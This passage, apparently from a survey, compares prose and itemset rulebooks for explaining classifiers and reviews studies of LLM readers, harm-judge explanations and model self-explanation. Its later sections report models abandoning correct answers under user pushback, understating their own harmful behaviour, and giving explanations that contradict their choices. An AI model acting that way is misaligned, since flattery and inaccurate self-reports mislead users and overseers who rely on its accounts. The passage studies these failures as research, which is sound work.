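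Hart also imagines a world in which rules would never require a fresh choice, because it would have a finite number of features and people would know every way these could combine. The bank's table comes close. With the ranges used earlier to count itemsets, there are only 5 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 200 kinds of applicant, and a rulebook could label each one. Nobody could list every kind of hospital summary. The bank can therefore avoid most of the uncertainty in its rules by using exact conditions, if it gives up the readability of prose, but a hospital may not have that option.

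### Describing curves in words

Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, tested prose rules on both people and a language model. TSC stands for time-series classification, which means labelling sequences of measurements such as heartbeat recordings. Their method had three steps:

1. For each label that a classifier called MiniRocket gives, they selected three typical series, known as prototypes.
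2. They showed plots of the prototypes to a language model, GPT-5.1, and asked it for short rules that distinguish the classes. The rules could use phrases such as "falling trend" and "broad plateau" as well as numbers.
3. They gave a reader the explanation and some new series, and counted how often the reader predicted MiniRocket's label.

The labels all come from MiniRocket, so the scores measure fidelity rather than accuracy. The table shows the language-model reader's results alongside scores from an earlier study in which people saw only prototypes.

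| Dataset | Language model, prototypes only | Language model, rules | People, prototypes only (earlier study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 70% | 97% | 66% |
| UMD | 38% | 92% | 96% |
| ECG200 | 70% | 67% | 72% |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 | 58% | 57% | 72% |

The rules helped the language model greatly on two datasets and not at all on the other two. The UMD row also shows how much the reader matters. With prototypes alone, the language model did little better than guessing among the three classes, while people in the earlier study were nearly always right.

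Martí-Pérez and colleagues then recruited 20 participants, all graduate students in computer science or people with similar training. Each participant labelled ten series from Chinatown and ten from ECG200, with prototypes in both tasks but the rules in only one. Average agreement with MiniRocket was 0.784 without the rules and 0.861 with them. Most of the gain came from Chinatown, where agreement rose from 0.798 to 0.930. On ECG200 it rose only from 0.770 to 0.793, yet participants' confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.679 to 4.133.

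The wording of the rules helps explain the difference. The Chinatown rules separate the classes by whether early values average "around 0.1 or higher" or stay below about 0.1. The reader has to decide where the "early region" ends, but otherwise this is close to an itemset rule. The ECG200 rules contrast a slow recovery with a fast one, and describe a late region "often showing an upward bump" and a series that "tends to drift downward". In interviews, participants complained mainly about words like these, which were hard to apply to borderline curves. ECG200 is also a harder dataset, so the wording may not be the only cause.

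The jump in confidence is worrying because it suggests readers may not notice when a rule is too vague for them to apply reliably. The second bank employee would likewise feel that drawing the line at £25,000 every time was following the rules, and nothing in the text would reveal the 54 extra errors.

For each dataset, the participants used the ruleset that had worked best for the language model. The language model's score overestimated human performance with the Chinatown rules (100 per cent for the model, 93 for people) and underestimated it with the ECG200 rules (74 per cent for the model, 79 for people). The comparison is rough because people labelled far fewer series.

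The study was small, and its participants were probably better than most people at reading plots. Thirteen of the 20 did better with rules than without, four did equally well and three did worse. Each person had rules for only one dataset, so these comparisons are between different datasets, although the design balanced which one came with rules. Choosing the best of three rulesets may also make the method look better than it is. The content of the rules the language model wrote for ECG200 varied considerably from one attempt to the next.

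### How far readers disagree

Readers disagree much more about some rules than others. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all PhD students, wrote instructions for 14 classification tasks from published political science studies. The three then applied each set of instructions to 100 texts without discussing the difficult cases. On average, any two of them agreed on 98.7 per cent of texts when identifying negative campaigning, but on only 53.3 per cent when identifying emotive rhetoric, which was no better than chance. Trained coders would probably have agreed more often, but people given a prose rulebook usually have no training in it either.

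Nakamura and colleagues gave the same instructions to 13 language models. All but the oldest agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. Both the models and a group of 165 crowd workers disagreed among themselves mainly over the texts that had divided the students. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from unclear texts and instructions rather than careless readers.

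Language models can disagree considerably even when they apply the same long, detailed text. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 chatbot answers complied with OpenAI's published specification for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1 per cent of the answers, compared with about 36 per cent for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each pair agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of answers. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the specification rather than oversights. For example, one answer gave a simplified example of how a bank might assess the risk of a loan. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it because it was clearly educational, but o3 objected that it had no disclaimer about financial advice. The researchers designed the test questions to set values against each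 other, so everyday questions might cause less disagreement.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) also found disagreement over ordinary conversations when they asked five models to apply 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules this happened in over 85 per cent. One of those two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and it is hard to say whether, for example, a correct answer to a programming question does that. The measure is strict, since it counts a four-to-one split as a lack of consensus even though six of the ten possible pairs of models agree.

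Some of the disagreement between models comes from inconsistency within each model rather than from different understandings of the principles. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, when two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time on which answer it favoured. But a single model given the same case twice gave the same judgement only 80.5 per cent of the time.

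Dong and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. Let x be the probability that a given reader would refuse an applicant, and let m be the average of x over all readers. Their disagreement score for that applicant is 4m(1 − m), which is 0 when all readers are certain of the same answer and 1 when the combined verdict is a coin toss. The score is the sum of two parts:

- The average of 4x(1 − x) over readers, which measures how undecided each reader is.
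- Four times the variance of x, which measures how much readers differ from one another.

Suppose an applicant has heavy debts and an income of £22,000. If half the bank's employees would certainly refuse and the other half would certainly approve, the score is 1 and all of it comes from differences between readers. If every employee is completely undecided, the score is also 1, but all of it comes from indecision.

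It is hard to tell how ambiguous a text is just by reading it. Dong and colleagues had people apply 20 policies on university speech to real controversies and ranked the policies by how much the readers disagreed. A language model's direct ratings of ambiguity were only weakly related to this ranking. Having a model play 30 different readers and apply the policies to cases worked better, but the rank correlation was still a moderate 0.48. They also built a set of policies in which the decisive-sounding ones caused disagreement, and the direct ratings ranked these policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order. A rulebook's author should therefore not assume that firm wording will produce consistent labels.

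Rewriting the rules often helps. Nakamura and colleagues revised the instructions for one task, adding clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the newer language models improved too, but two small ones did worse with the more complicated instructions.

He and colleagues had a language model rewrite rules and kept the versions that produced the least disagreement among readers. The readers in this experiment were a single model following 12 strategies of legal interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. The disagreement score was 0 for a unanimous verdict and 1 for an even split. Changing "minimize long-term risks for humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" lowered the average score from 0.337 to 0.016.

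Such improvements can come from changing what a rule requires. Another of the original rules required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revised version required it not to "promote or condone" torture. A soup recipe complies with the new version, but it is unclear whether it complies with the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the revision saw no substantial change in meaning, yet cases like the recipe may account for the extra agreement. For a rulebook that describes a classifier, agreement between readers is only useful if they agree on the right label. The bank could end the dispute between its employees by defining "little income" as under £25,000, and both would then match the model on 88.2 per cent of applicants.

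### Naming one reader

One response is to make the reader part of the method. The bank could specify one language model and one prompt, and define the rulebook's meaning by how that model applies it. With r fixed, g(R, r, x) depends only on the rulebook and the applicant, so the bank can report a single fidelity figure and cheaply test the rulebook on thousands of applicants. This is a good solution for comparing rulebooks under the same conditions or running one as a program.

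*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether language models could judge the ordinary meaning of words in legal disputes. The answers varied with the model's family and size and with the phrasing of the question, and some models' answers correlated with human judgments only for certain phrasings. The bank would therefore need to specify the exact model and prompt, and remove any randomness from the model's answers. A general instruction about interpretation would not be enough. When He and colleagues told all five of their models to follow the same interpretive strategy, disagreement usually fell but did not disappear, much as Hart would have predicted.

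Even when a language model applies the rules with perfect consistency, the fidelity figure describes the model's reading rather than the user's. If the model treats £20,000 as the limit for "little income", the bank can truthfully report a fidelity of 93.0 per cent, but the second employee, using the same text, would still be right only 88.2 per cent of the time. The gap could be wider if the model partly ignores the text, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as readers can bypass the explanations they receive.

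The user also can no longer work out the answer from the text. An applicant who earns £22,000 and has heavy debts cannot tell from the words "little income" whether the rule applies, and would have to ask the language model. The explanation of one black box would then depend on another. The bank could avoid this by entering invented applications, finding the income at which the language model's label changes, and printing that number in the rulebook. But the phrase would then be an exact condition, which the bank could apply without the language model. A hospital could not do the same with "unstable", because there is no single number to find.

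Naming a reader can also make one reasonable interpretation look like the only correct one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises this concern about Kevin Newsom, a US judge who used ChatGPT to test the meaning of words such as "landscaping". Doing so assumes there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. The first assumption matters less for a rulebook that describes a classifier, because the classifier's labels show which interpretation fits best. But people who read the rulebook will not know which one that is unless someone tells them.

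If only software will use the rulebook, the bank can reasonably choose one fixed reader and report that reader's score. If applicants or staff will use it, the bank also needs to give the text and a set of applications to several such people. It can then count how often each person's decisions match the model's and how often people agree with one another.

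## How prose rulebooks are extracted from a model

A person can write a rulebook for a model by studying its decisions and noting the patterns. Few people could do this for a model that judges thousands of texts a day, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Some methods explain many single decisions and merge the explanations into general rules. Others show a language model a sample of inputs and labels and ask it to describe the pattern. If the classifier is itself a language model, researchers can also ask it what rule it follows.

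### Rules made of words

*From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) presents GELPE, which builds rules from the words that seem to influence a text classifier's labels most. A local explainer first scores every word in a sample of texts by its contribution to the classifier's label. GELPE averages each word's scores across the sample and keeps the top 50 to 250 words for each label, along with pairs of these words that occur close together. It then builds a table with a row for each text and columns that record which of these words and pairs the text contains. From this table, GELPE fits a decision tree to the classifier's labels and turns each path through the tree into a rule in a decision list that ends with a default.

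GELPE's rules are itemset rules over words, and some are easy to understand. For example, its rules for how BERT, an early language model, detects spam in YouTube comments use words such as "subscribe" and the misspelling "suscribe". With LIME as the local explainer, 32 rules matched BERT on 88 per cent of comments, and 57 rules matched it on 94 per cent. Results were worse for identifying moral values in tweets about the 2016 US election, where the best list reached only 76.8 per cent agreement, with 369 rules averaging 18 conditions each.

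The rules also depend on the local explainer. Agiollo and colleagues compared seven explainers on nine datasets and found that most pairs of explainers gave word scores with little or no correlation. Even the scores from LIME and SHAP, which both alter a text and observe the output, were uncorrelated. Agiollo and colleagues suggest that fidelity can show which explainers are more reliable. But on the election tweets, lists based on LIME and on a simple gradient method scored 76.7 and 76.8 per cent, too close to show which words BERT relied on.

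### How CLoVE explains one verdict

A rule about the word "stabbing" misses a text that describes a stabbing in other words. Gajcin and colleagues therefore build their rules from concepts, such as "violent language". They explain two language-model judges of harmful content, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, and begin with an algorithm called CLoVE that explains one verdict at a time. For the fish question, "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", CLoVE explains the judge's verdict of "harmful" in four steps:

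1. A language model called the generator writes reasons for each possible label and shortens them to concepts. Here it suggests concepts that would make the question harmful and others that would make it harmless. The generator is a separate model because many judges can output only a label.
2. LIME removes words from the question, observes how the judge's output changes, and estimates how much each word matters. Here "cut off" counts towards "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" count towards "harmless".
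3. Another language model, the verifier, keeps a concept only if the influential words support it. For example, "murder" and "stabbing" would support "violent language".
4. CLoVE combines the remaining concepts into a local rule. The result for the fish question is "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry".

The DESPITE part helps someone correct the judge, since it suggests adding an exception for cooking. Similarly, if the judge flags a question about building a weapon in Minecraft despite the video-game context, the criterion probably needs an exception for fiction.

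However, only the LIME step tests the judge. The generator is a different model, so its reasons are guesses, and the verifier only compares them with a list of words. Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE checks whether concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but the algorithm never adds or removes a concept to see whether the verdict changes. LIME shows that the words "cut off" matter, but not why. The judge might be flagging distressing imagery, or it might also flag a question about cutting off the electricity. The verifier's check is also lenient, since it accepted "genuine inquiry" although "fish" and "cooking" barely support it.

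### How GloVE merges the explanations

GloVE, the companion algorithm, combines these local rules into a rulebook. It first draws a graph in which every concept is a node, grouped by the label it supports. Arrows run from the BECAUSE concepts of each local rule to its DESPITE concepts, so "cutting off heads" has an arrow to "culinary context" and another to "genuine inquiry".

GloVE then simplifies the graph in rounds. In each round, it picks a cluster of similar concepts that support the same label, and a language model proposes several names for the cluster. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept entails each name. GloVE chooses the name that the most concepts entail with probability above a threshold t, merges those concepts into one node with that name, and moves their arrows to it. After the last round, each remaining concept becomes a rule of the form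 "harmful IF u DESPITE v₁, v₂, …", where the v's are the concepts that u has arrows to.

Gajcin and colleagues prove that every arrow in the original graph has a counterpart in the final one. They also give a lower bound on how well the original concepts support the final ones, but each round multiplies this bound by the threshold t. With t = 0.9, five rounds reduce it to 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent of its starting value.

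Even perfect entailment would not show that the judge follows the merged rule. Beheading is violent, but a judge that flags beheading may not flag other kinds of violence. FactReasoner can reject a name that is too narrow for its cluster, but not one that is too broad. Choosing the name that most concepts entail may even favour vague names, because almost any concept on the harmful side would entail "dangerous or upsetting content".

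Merging can also create combinations that no local rule contained. Suppose one local rule links "cutting off heads" to "culinary context" and another links "making a weapon" to "video game". If GloVE merges the two harmful concepts into "violent acts", the new rule also covers cutting off heads in a video game, which the judge may never have labeled harmful.

*GIFT* (Zablocki et al., 2026) also goes from local explanations to global ones, but it explains image classifiers and starts from counterfactuals, which are edits to an input that change its label.

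### What "despite" means to the program

A GloVE rule of the form "harmful IF u DESPITE v₁, v₂, …" applies only if the text contains u and at least one of the v's. In ordinary English, by contrast, "It approves people with a guarantor despite heavy debts" implies that people with a guarantor and light debts get approved too. A GloVE rule based on the fish question would cover a recipe that involves cutting off heads, but not a request to cut off heads with no innocent context, which the judge seems more likely to label harmful. GloVE writes a rule without DESPITE only for concepts that have no arrows.

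This can change a rulebook's fidelity considerably. Suppose GloVE treated the two conditions of the bank's rule A as one concept, did the same for rule B, and produced these rules:

- Refuse IF little income and heavy debts DESPITE an established account, a guarantor.
- Refuse IF new customer without a guarantor DESPITE adequate income, light debts.

Most people would read these as rules A and B with added remarks. If they used the same cut-off points, they would match the loan model on 930 of the 1,000 applicants. A program that followed GloVE's procedure would apply the upper rule only to the 120 people who meet A but not B, and the lower rule only to the 50 who meet B but not A. The 30 who meet both conditions have nothing in their favour, so neither rule covers them and they get the default, approval. The model refuses all 30, and they are the clearest refusals in the dataset, so fidelity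 falls from 93 to 90 per cent.

Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity using the program's interpretation of "despite". People who read the word in the usual way could apply the same rules and get a different score.

### How well GloVE's rules match the judges

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE on seven collections of texts. The table shows the percentage of texts on which each method's rules matched the judge's verdict.

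| Collection | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE did better than GELPE on six collections and tied on BeaverTails. For LlamaGuard, GELPE did better on five, tied on BeaverTails and did worse on SafeRLHF. But on some of the collections where GELPE did better, its rules apparently matched LlamaGuard mainly by calling texts harmless. Their F1 score, which is low if rules miss most of the harmful texts, was 0.28 on OpenAIMod and 0.08 on XSTest, compared with 0.67 and 0.66 for GloVE.

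GloVE's highest scores are also easy to overrate. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist almost entirely of harmful requests, and the judges label nearly all of them harmful. A rulebook with the single rule "everything is harmful" would match the judges about as well as GloVE did. GELPE is a weak competitor on these datasets, since its fidelity of 34 and 22 per cent to Granite Guardian shows that its rules labelled most of the requests harmless. BeaverTails, OpenAIMod, SafeRLHF and XSTest mix harmful and harmless texts. GloVE's fidelity on them ranged from 57 to 84 per cent, though these figures still need correcting for unequal class sizes.

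Gajcin and colleagues also altered 100 texts from each of five collections to test the robustness of the judges and the rules. When they pasted unrelated material around the OpenAIMod texts, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. They count this as robustness, which would be good in a harm detector, but a description of Granite Guardian should make the same mistakes as Granite Guardian. The rules and Granite Guardian were about equally accurate on the full collection. If that was also true of these 100 texts before they were altered, the two must have disagreed on at least about 32 per cent of the altered versions.

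In another experiment, Gajcin and colleagues removed FactReasoner from GloVE. They report that this lowered fidelity to Granite Guardian on every collection, but their figures show a rise from 93 to 100 per cent on HarmBench. On SimpleSafetyTests, fidelity fell from 99 per cent to zero. Because both collections are almost entirely harmful, these scores suggest that the rulebooks labelled every text "harmful" on HarmBench and "harmless" on SimpleSafetyTests.

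FactReasoner raised fidelity to LlamaGuard on SafeRLHF from 32 to 77 per cent. On OpenAIMod, removing it raised fidelity to LlamaGuard from 56 to 73 per cent, but the F1 score fell to zero because the resulting rulebook never correctly identified a harmful text. Results for the full version of GloVE also varied between experiments. On OpenAIMod, it matched Granite Guardian on 83 per cent of texts in the main comparison and 74 per cent in this experiment.

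A small user study found no clear benefit for people. Eighteen colleagues of the researchers received rules from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted the judge's verdicts on ten prompts from XSTest. They were right 60 per cent of the time with GloVE's rules and 58 per cent with GELPE's. If the groups were equal in size, the difference was about two answers out of 90 per group. Nobody made predictions without rules, so the study can't show whether either rulebook helped. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful, but Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to understand them.

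### Generalizing from inputs and outputs

A simpler method is to give a language model a table of inputs and labels and ask what rule would produce the labels. This needs no local explainer and works for any classifier whose decisions have been recorded. GPT-5.1 wrote the time-series rules through a version of this method, using plots of typical curves, and *GnnXemplar* similarly writes rules for networks from representative examples.

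The sample limits what the language model can find. A random sample of 100 loan applicants would include about eight who meet rule B, of whom the model refuses about six. It would include only three or four refused applicants whom neither rule covers. A language model would have little chance of finding anything those three or four have in common, and the sample would be too small to rule out coincidence.

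In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) tested a related task, describing how two classifiers differ. They trained pairs of classifiers to predict blood donations, diabetes or car ratings. The two in each pair were about equally accurate but disagreed on 15 to 30 per cent of inputs. A language model saw roughly 150 rows with both classifiers' labels and had to describe the differences using numerical ranges, avoiding words like "high" and "low". Another language model, Llama 3.3, then received the description, some new rows and one classifier's labels, and had to predict the other classifier's labels.

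For pairs of models that disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of inputs, the reader was right 60 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the data, the models and who wrote the description. Doda and colleagues point out that this is well above random guessing, but the reader already had one model's labels, and copying them would have been right 75 to 80 per cent of the time. On the car data, no description got the reader above 75 per cent.

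Inputs on which the two models disagree provide a better test. With two possible labels, a reader that ignored the descriptions and used its own judgement would match exactly one of the models on each input, so its score would average 50 per cent across the two. On these inputs, Llama 3.3 scored 50 to 61 per cent for diabetes and 55 to 72 per cent for blood donations. The blood-donation descriptions therefore seem to have carried some information, but the diabetes descriptions may have carried very little.

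Two descriptions of the same pair of blood-donation models contradicted each other. According to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when all the features had very low values, model 1 predicted a donation and model 2 did not. GPT-4o's description reversed these predictions for an overlapping set of values. Both descriptions were full of exact ranges, and neither indicated that it might be wrong. The ranges were also hard to interpret because the researchers had rescaled the data, so the time since someone's last donation could be around −90 months.

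Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, use a template rather than a language model to summarize a policy, which chooses an action in each situation much as a classifier chooses a label. Their program converts each number in a log of past decisions to a level such as "low" or "high", groups similar situations, and fills in the template to produce text such as "income is low AND debt is high". They also tried three language models for this step, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting it.

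Another program turns the text back into rules and checks them against the log. This reveals conflicts hidden in the text. The loan model approves 15 of the 150 applicants who meet rule A, so its condition, "income is low AND debt is high", could appear under both "approve" and "refuse". One of the researchers' solutions is to choose the action that was more common under that condition. If a situation matches no description, the program uses the most similar description.

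Access to a model's internals can help a lot, but mainly if they are already close to rules. When Doda and colleagues gave the writer the splits of the decision trees it was describing, the reader's score rose to between 80 and 91 per cent. The weights of neural networks and of simpler linear models helped much less. A language model given a tree's splits mostly has to translate them into prose, which is harder to do with a neural network's weights.

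*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from a large language model trained as a classifier. It finds variables in the model's internal activity, names each one with a word from the model's vocabulary, and learns rules that use them. Across six two-label tasks, a rule with one variable matched an average of 76.7 per cent of the classifier's decisions, and rules with 16 variables matched 88.8 per cent. Most of the information in these variables went beyond whether particular words appeared in the text, so a person could not apply the rules just by looking for those words. Gao and colleagues instead trained a small text model to predict each variable's state, so the rules can run without the original classifier.

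### Asking the model itself

The bank cannot ask its loan model for a rulebook, because the model outputs only decisions. A language model used as a classifier can respond fluently to that request, and its response might draw on information about its own decisions that an outsider would have to infer.

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested this with rules they had chosen. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, labels short strings of words according to rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They trained GPT-3 until it followed ten of these rules almost perfectly, even on strings designed to cause mistakes, and then asked it to state each rule. It was wrong in all 200 tests. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, it still got seven of the ten rules wrong every time.

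GPT-4 did much better without any of this training, stating the rule correctly 72 per cent of the time for the three rules it had applied best. However, the prompts in both tests included labelled examples. GPT-3 failed even with these, but GPT-4 may have inferred the rule from them, as the language models in VERBA do, without examining its own decisions. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. Sherburn and colleagues did most of this work by June 2023, and both models are long out of date, but the same doubt applies to newer models tested in this way.

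*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared GPT-4's stated rules with its labels. GPT-4 saw coloured shapes, some of which had an invented property called "wudsy", and had to state the rule for being wudsy before labelling more shapes. For 34 rules built only from "and", "or" and "not", its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3 per cent of the time, but its final stated rule matched the true one in only 15 of the 34 cases. When the true rule was that an object is wudsy if it is either a circle or blue but not both, GPT-4's rule covered only large green and medium yellow circles. An incorrect rule like this can still accurately describe GPT-4's own behaviour if GPT-4 applies it consistently.

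The 96.3 per cent is less impressive if GPT-4 wrote the rule first and then followed it when labelling. Asking for the rule also seems to have changed GPT-4's answers. On the last quarter of the objects, its accuracy was 98.7 per cent when it only had to label them and 93.4 per cent when it also had to state a rule. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the general problem that asking for an explanation in the prompt may influence the decision being explained. A fairer test would collect the labels and the rule in separate conversations.

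More recent models struggle to predict their own behaviour even when they can describe it at length. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer, whatever the subject.

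Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers predicted the models' behaviour slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35. If a model had privileged knowledge of its own behaviour, its answers about itself should have predicted that behaviour best. The models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than they expected of AI agents in general. The newest models in the study were better at predicting what AI assistants do, but no better at identifying how they differed from other assistants.

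One of the tests is close to the bank's situation because it measures demographic bias in decisions about people. It was also one of the tests on which models differed most, so there were substantial differences for self-reports to reflect. The correlation for direct self-reports was still only −0.11. It rose to 0.26 with the exact questions, but it was also 0.26 when the researchers asked about AI agents in general. If a bank asked its language model how it treats new customers, the answer might therefore describe what people expect of such models, and the bank could easily mistake it for a description of its own model.

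*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar problem with a much simpler trait. Models' ratings of their own verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote. Because the sample was 25 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5.

Explanations of single decisions seem to be more useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, other models predicted a model's decisions on related inputs more accurately, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, after reading its explanation of one decision. The explanations could still mislead badly. In a dilemma about whether to swerve to avoid pedestrians, one model's choice contradicted its explanation after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. A researcher could merge many such explanations into a rulebook, but it would also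 have GloVE's problems with broad names and new combinations.

Training may improve what models report about their decisions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts an extra detail into a prompt and checks whether the model's decision changes. The method rewards the model for mentioning the detail if it changed the decision, and for omitting it otherwise. This is a sensible target because it depends on what the model does rather than on how convincing the explanation sounds. But training can also change the behaviour that a model is learning to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own past behaviour, the models got better at predicting the behaviours covered, but those behaviours also shifted, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

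## Prose rules and itemset rules compared

The loan model is simple enough for either kind of rule to describe it well. The bank's text has 19 words, and rules A and B, written out with the default, have 25. For other models, one form can be far longer than the other.

### Models that are easier to describe in prose

Suppose another lender's application form has ten boxes for warning signs, such as a missed payment or a recent change of address. Its model follows an 11-word rule: "Refuse if at least five of the ten boxes are ticked."

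If the ten boxes are the only columns, an exact description needs 252 itemset rules. To see why, take a form with exactly five ticks. A rule that covers this form must require all five of those ticks. If it left one out, it would also cover the form without that tick, which has only four and which the model approves. But a rule that requires those five ticks covers no other form with exactly five, so each of these forms needs its own rule. The number of ways to choose five boxes from ten is:

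10! / (5! × 5!) = 252.

These 252 rules also cover every form with more than five ticks, so no others are needed. They contain 1,260 items in total. Describing the approvals instead, with refusal as the default, takes 210 rules, one for each way of leaving six boxes blank.

"Refuse if an odd number of boxes is ticked" is even harder to express with itemsets. Adding or removing a tick always changes the label, so a rule that leaves any box unspecified covers both refusals and approvals. An exact rule must therefore fix all ten boxes, so it covers only one form. Half of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible forms have an odd number of ticks, so covering the refusals takes 512 rules of ten items each.

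The lender might accept a rough description. Suppose all 1,024 forms are equally common. For the five-tick model, a rule that refuses anyone with ticks in boxes 1, 2 and 3 covers 128 forms. The model refuses 120 of these, so the rule has a confidence of about 94 per cent. For the odd-number model, any rule with fewer than ten items has a confidence of exactly 50 per cent. Using thirty exact rules and approving everyone else would match that model on 542 forms, or 52.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for approving everyone.

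Prose is shorter here because it can refer to a count. If someone adds a column for the number of ticks, the 252 rules become one rule with one item, "ticks ≥ 5". Prose still has the advantage that its author can use ideas such as counting, or a patient being unstable, without first needing a column for them.

### Models that are easier to describe with itemsets

A third lender's model sets a different debt limit for each range of income:

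| Income | Refuses if debt exceeds |
|---|---|
| Under £12,000 | 15% of income |
| £12,000 to £15,499 | 22% |
| £15,500 to £19,999 | 31% |
| £20,000 to £27,499 | 38% |
| £27,500 or more | 45% |

Each row is an itemset rule. A natural prose summary would be "It accepts less debt from people with lower incomes." This is true and easy to remember, but readers couldn't use it to label an applicant who earns £18,000 and has debts of 28 per cent. For that, the prose would have to include all five rows, which would make it a longer version of the itemset rules.

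Applicants can learn from the summary that paying off debt helps, and staff can use it to guess which of two similar applicants is more likely to be refused. With the table, someone who earns £18,000 and has debts equal to 33 per cent of their income can work out that paying off £360 would bring them down to the limit.

A language model asked to write features that classify a table well may end up writing exact conditions, even if it starts with ordinary language. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had a language model write ten yes-or-no features in ordinary language and answer them for each case. A simple weighted formula turned the answers into a label, and the language model then used the errors to replace the least useful features. On HELOC, the home-loan dataset, only two of the original ten features remained. The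 new ones included "Nr Trades Insolvent For Over 60 Days ≥ 1", which is effectively an item from an itemset rule. Accuracy rose from 65.3 to 69.0 per cent, compared with only 50.7 per cent when the same language model judged applicants directly.

### When the written rules are the classifier

Several recent experiments use learned rules to classify cases rather than to explain another model. Baker (2025) calls one such method Narrative Learning in *It's 2025*. A language model called the overseer writes instructions, and a cheaper one called the underling applies them to each case. The overseer then receives the scores and a few of the underling's right and wrong answers, and revises the instructions. This repeats until the validation scores stop improving.

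Language models have learned from their training data that few men survived the Titanic, so an overseer could write a good rule for that dataset without using the examples. Baker therefore disguised the three real datasets. Titanic passengers became medical patients, for example, and German credit records became data on coral reefs. The other three datasets were synthetic and had never been published.

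In its original terms, one of the Titanic rulebooks reads roughly as follows:

1. Anyone with four or more siblings or spouses aboard died.
2. Males aged 3.33 or over who boarded at Southampton died.
3. Females who boarded at Queenstown and paid less than 7.7 died.
4. Everyone else survived.

This is prose, but it is also an exact decision list. A few lines of code could apply it without a language model.

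Narrative Learning had the highest accuracy on five of the six datasets, including 78.4 per cent on Titanic, where the best competitor reached 76.5. However, several of the competitors' scores are implausible. A dummy classifier that always gives the most common label scored below 50 per cent on five of these two-class tasks. On one synthetic dataset it scored 23.1 per cent, so always giving the other label would have scored about 77, only three points below Narrative Learning. A Bayesian rule list scored 14.9 per cent on the credit data, so reversing its answers would have scored about 85, well above the best method's 71.0. The fitting or scoring probably went wrong. Baker's own results also conflict for another synthetic dataset, where he reports perfect test accuracy in the text but 75.0 per cent in the table.

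*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. In its system, CLIPPER, a language model writes each rule as a short Python function. CLIPPER then gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong, draws a new sample of up to 100, and prompts the model for another rule. It copies this loop from SLIPPER, an older rule learner that finds each rule by searching through possible conditions. Neither system uses a language model to apply the finished rules.

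With 1,200 training rows and 100 examples per rule for both systems, CLIPPER's average error on seven tabular datasets was 22.5 per cent and SLIPPER's was 23.4. When SLIPPER had 2,000 rows and could search all of them, its error was 21.3 per cent, lower than that of every version of CLIPPER. The language model had a much larger advantage on text. Given the same lists of words from 750 training texts, CLIPPER had an error of 16.4 per cent and SLIPPER 26.0.

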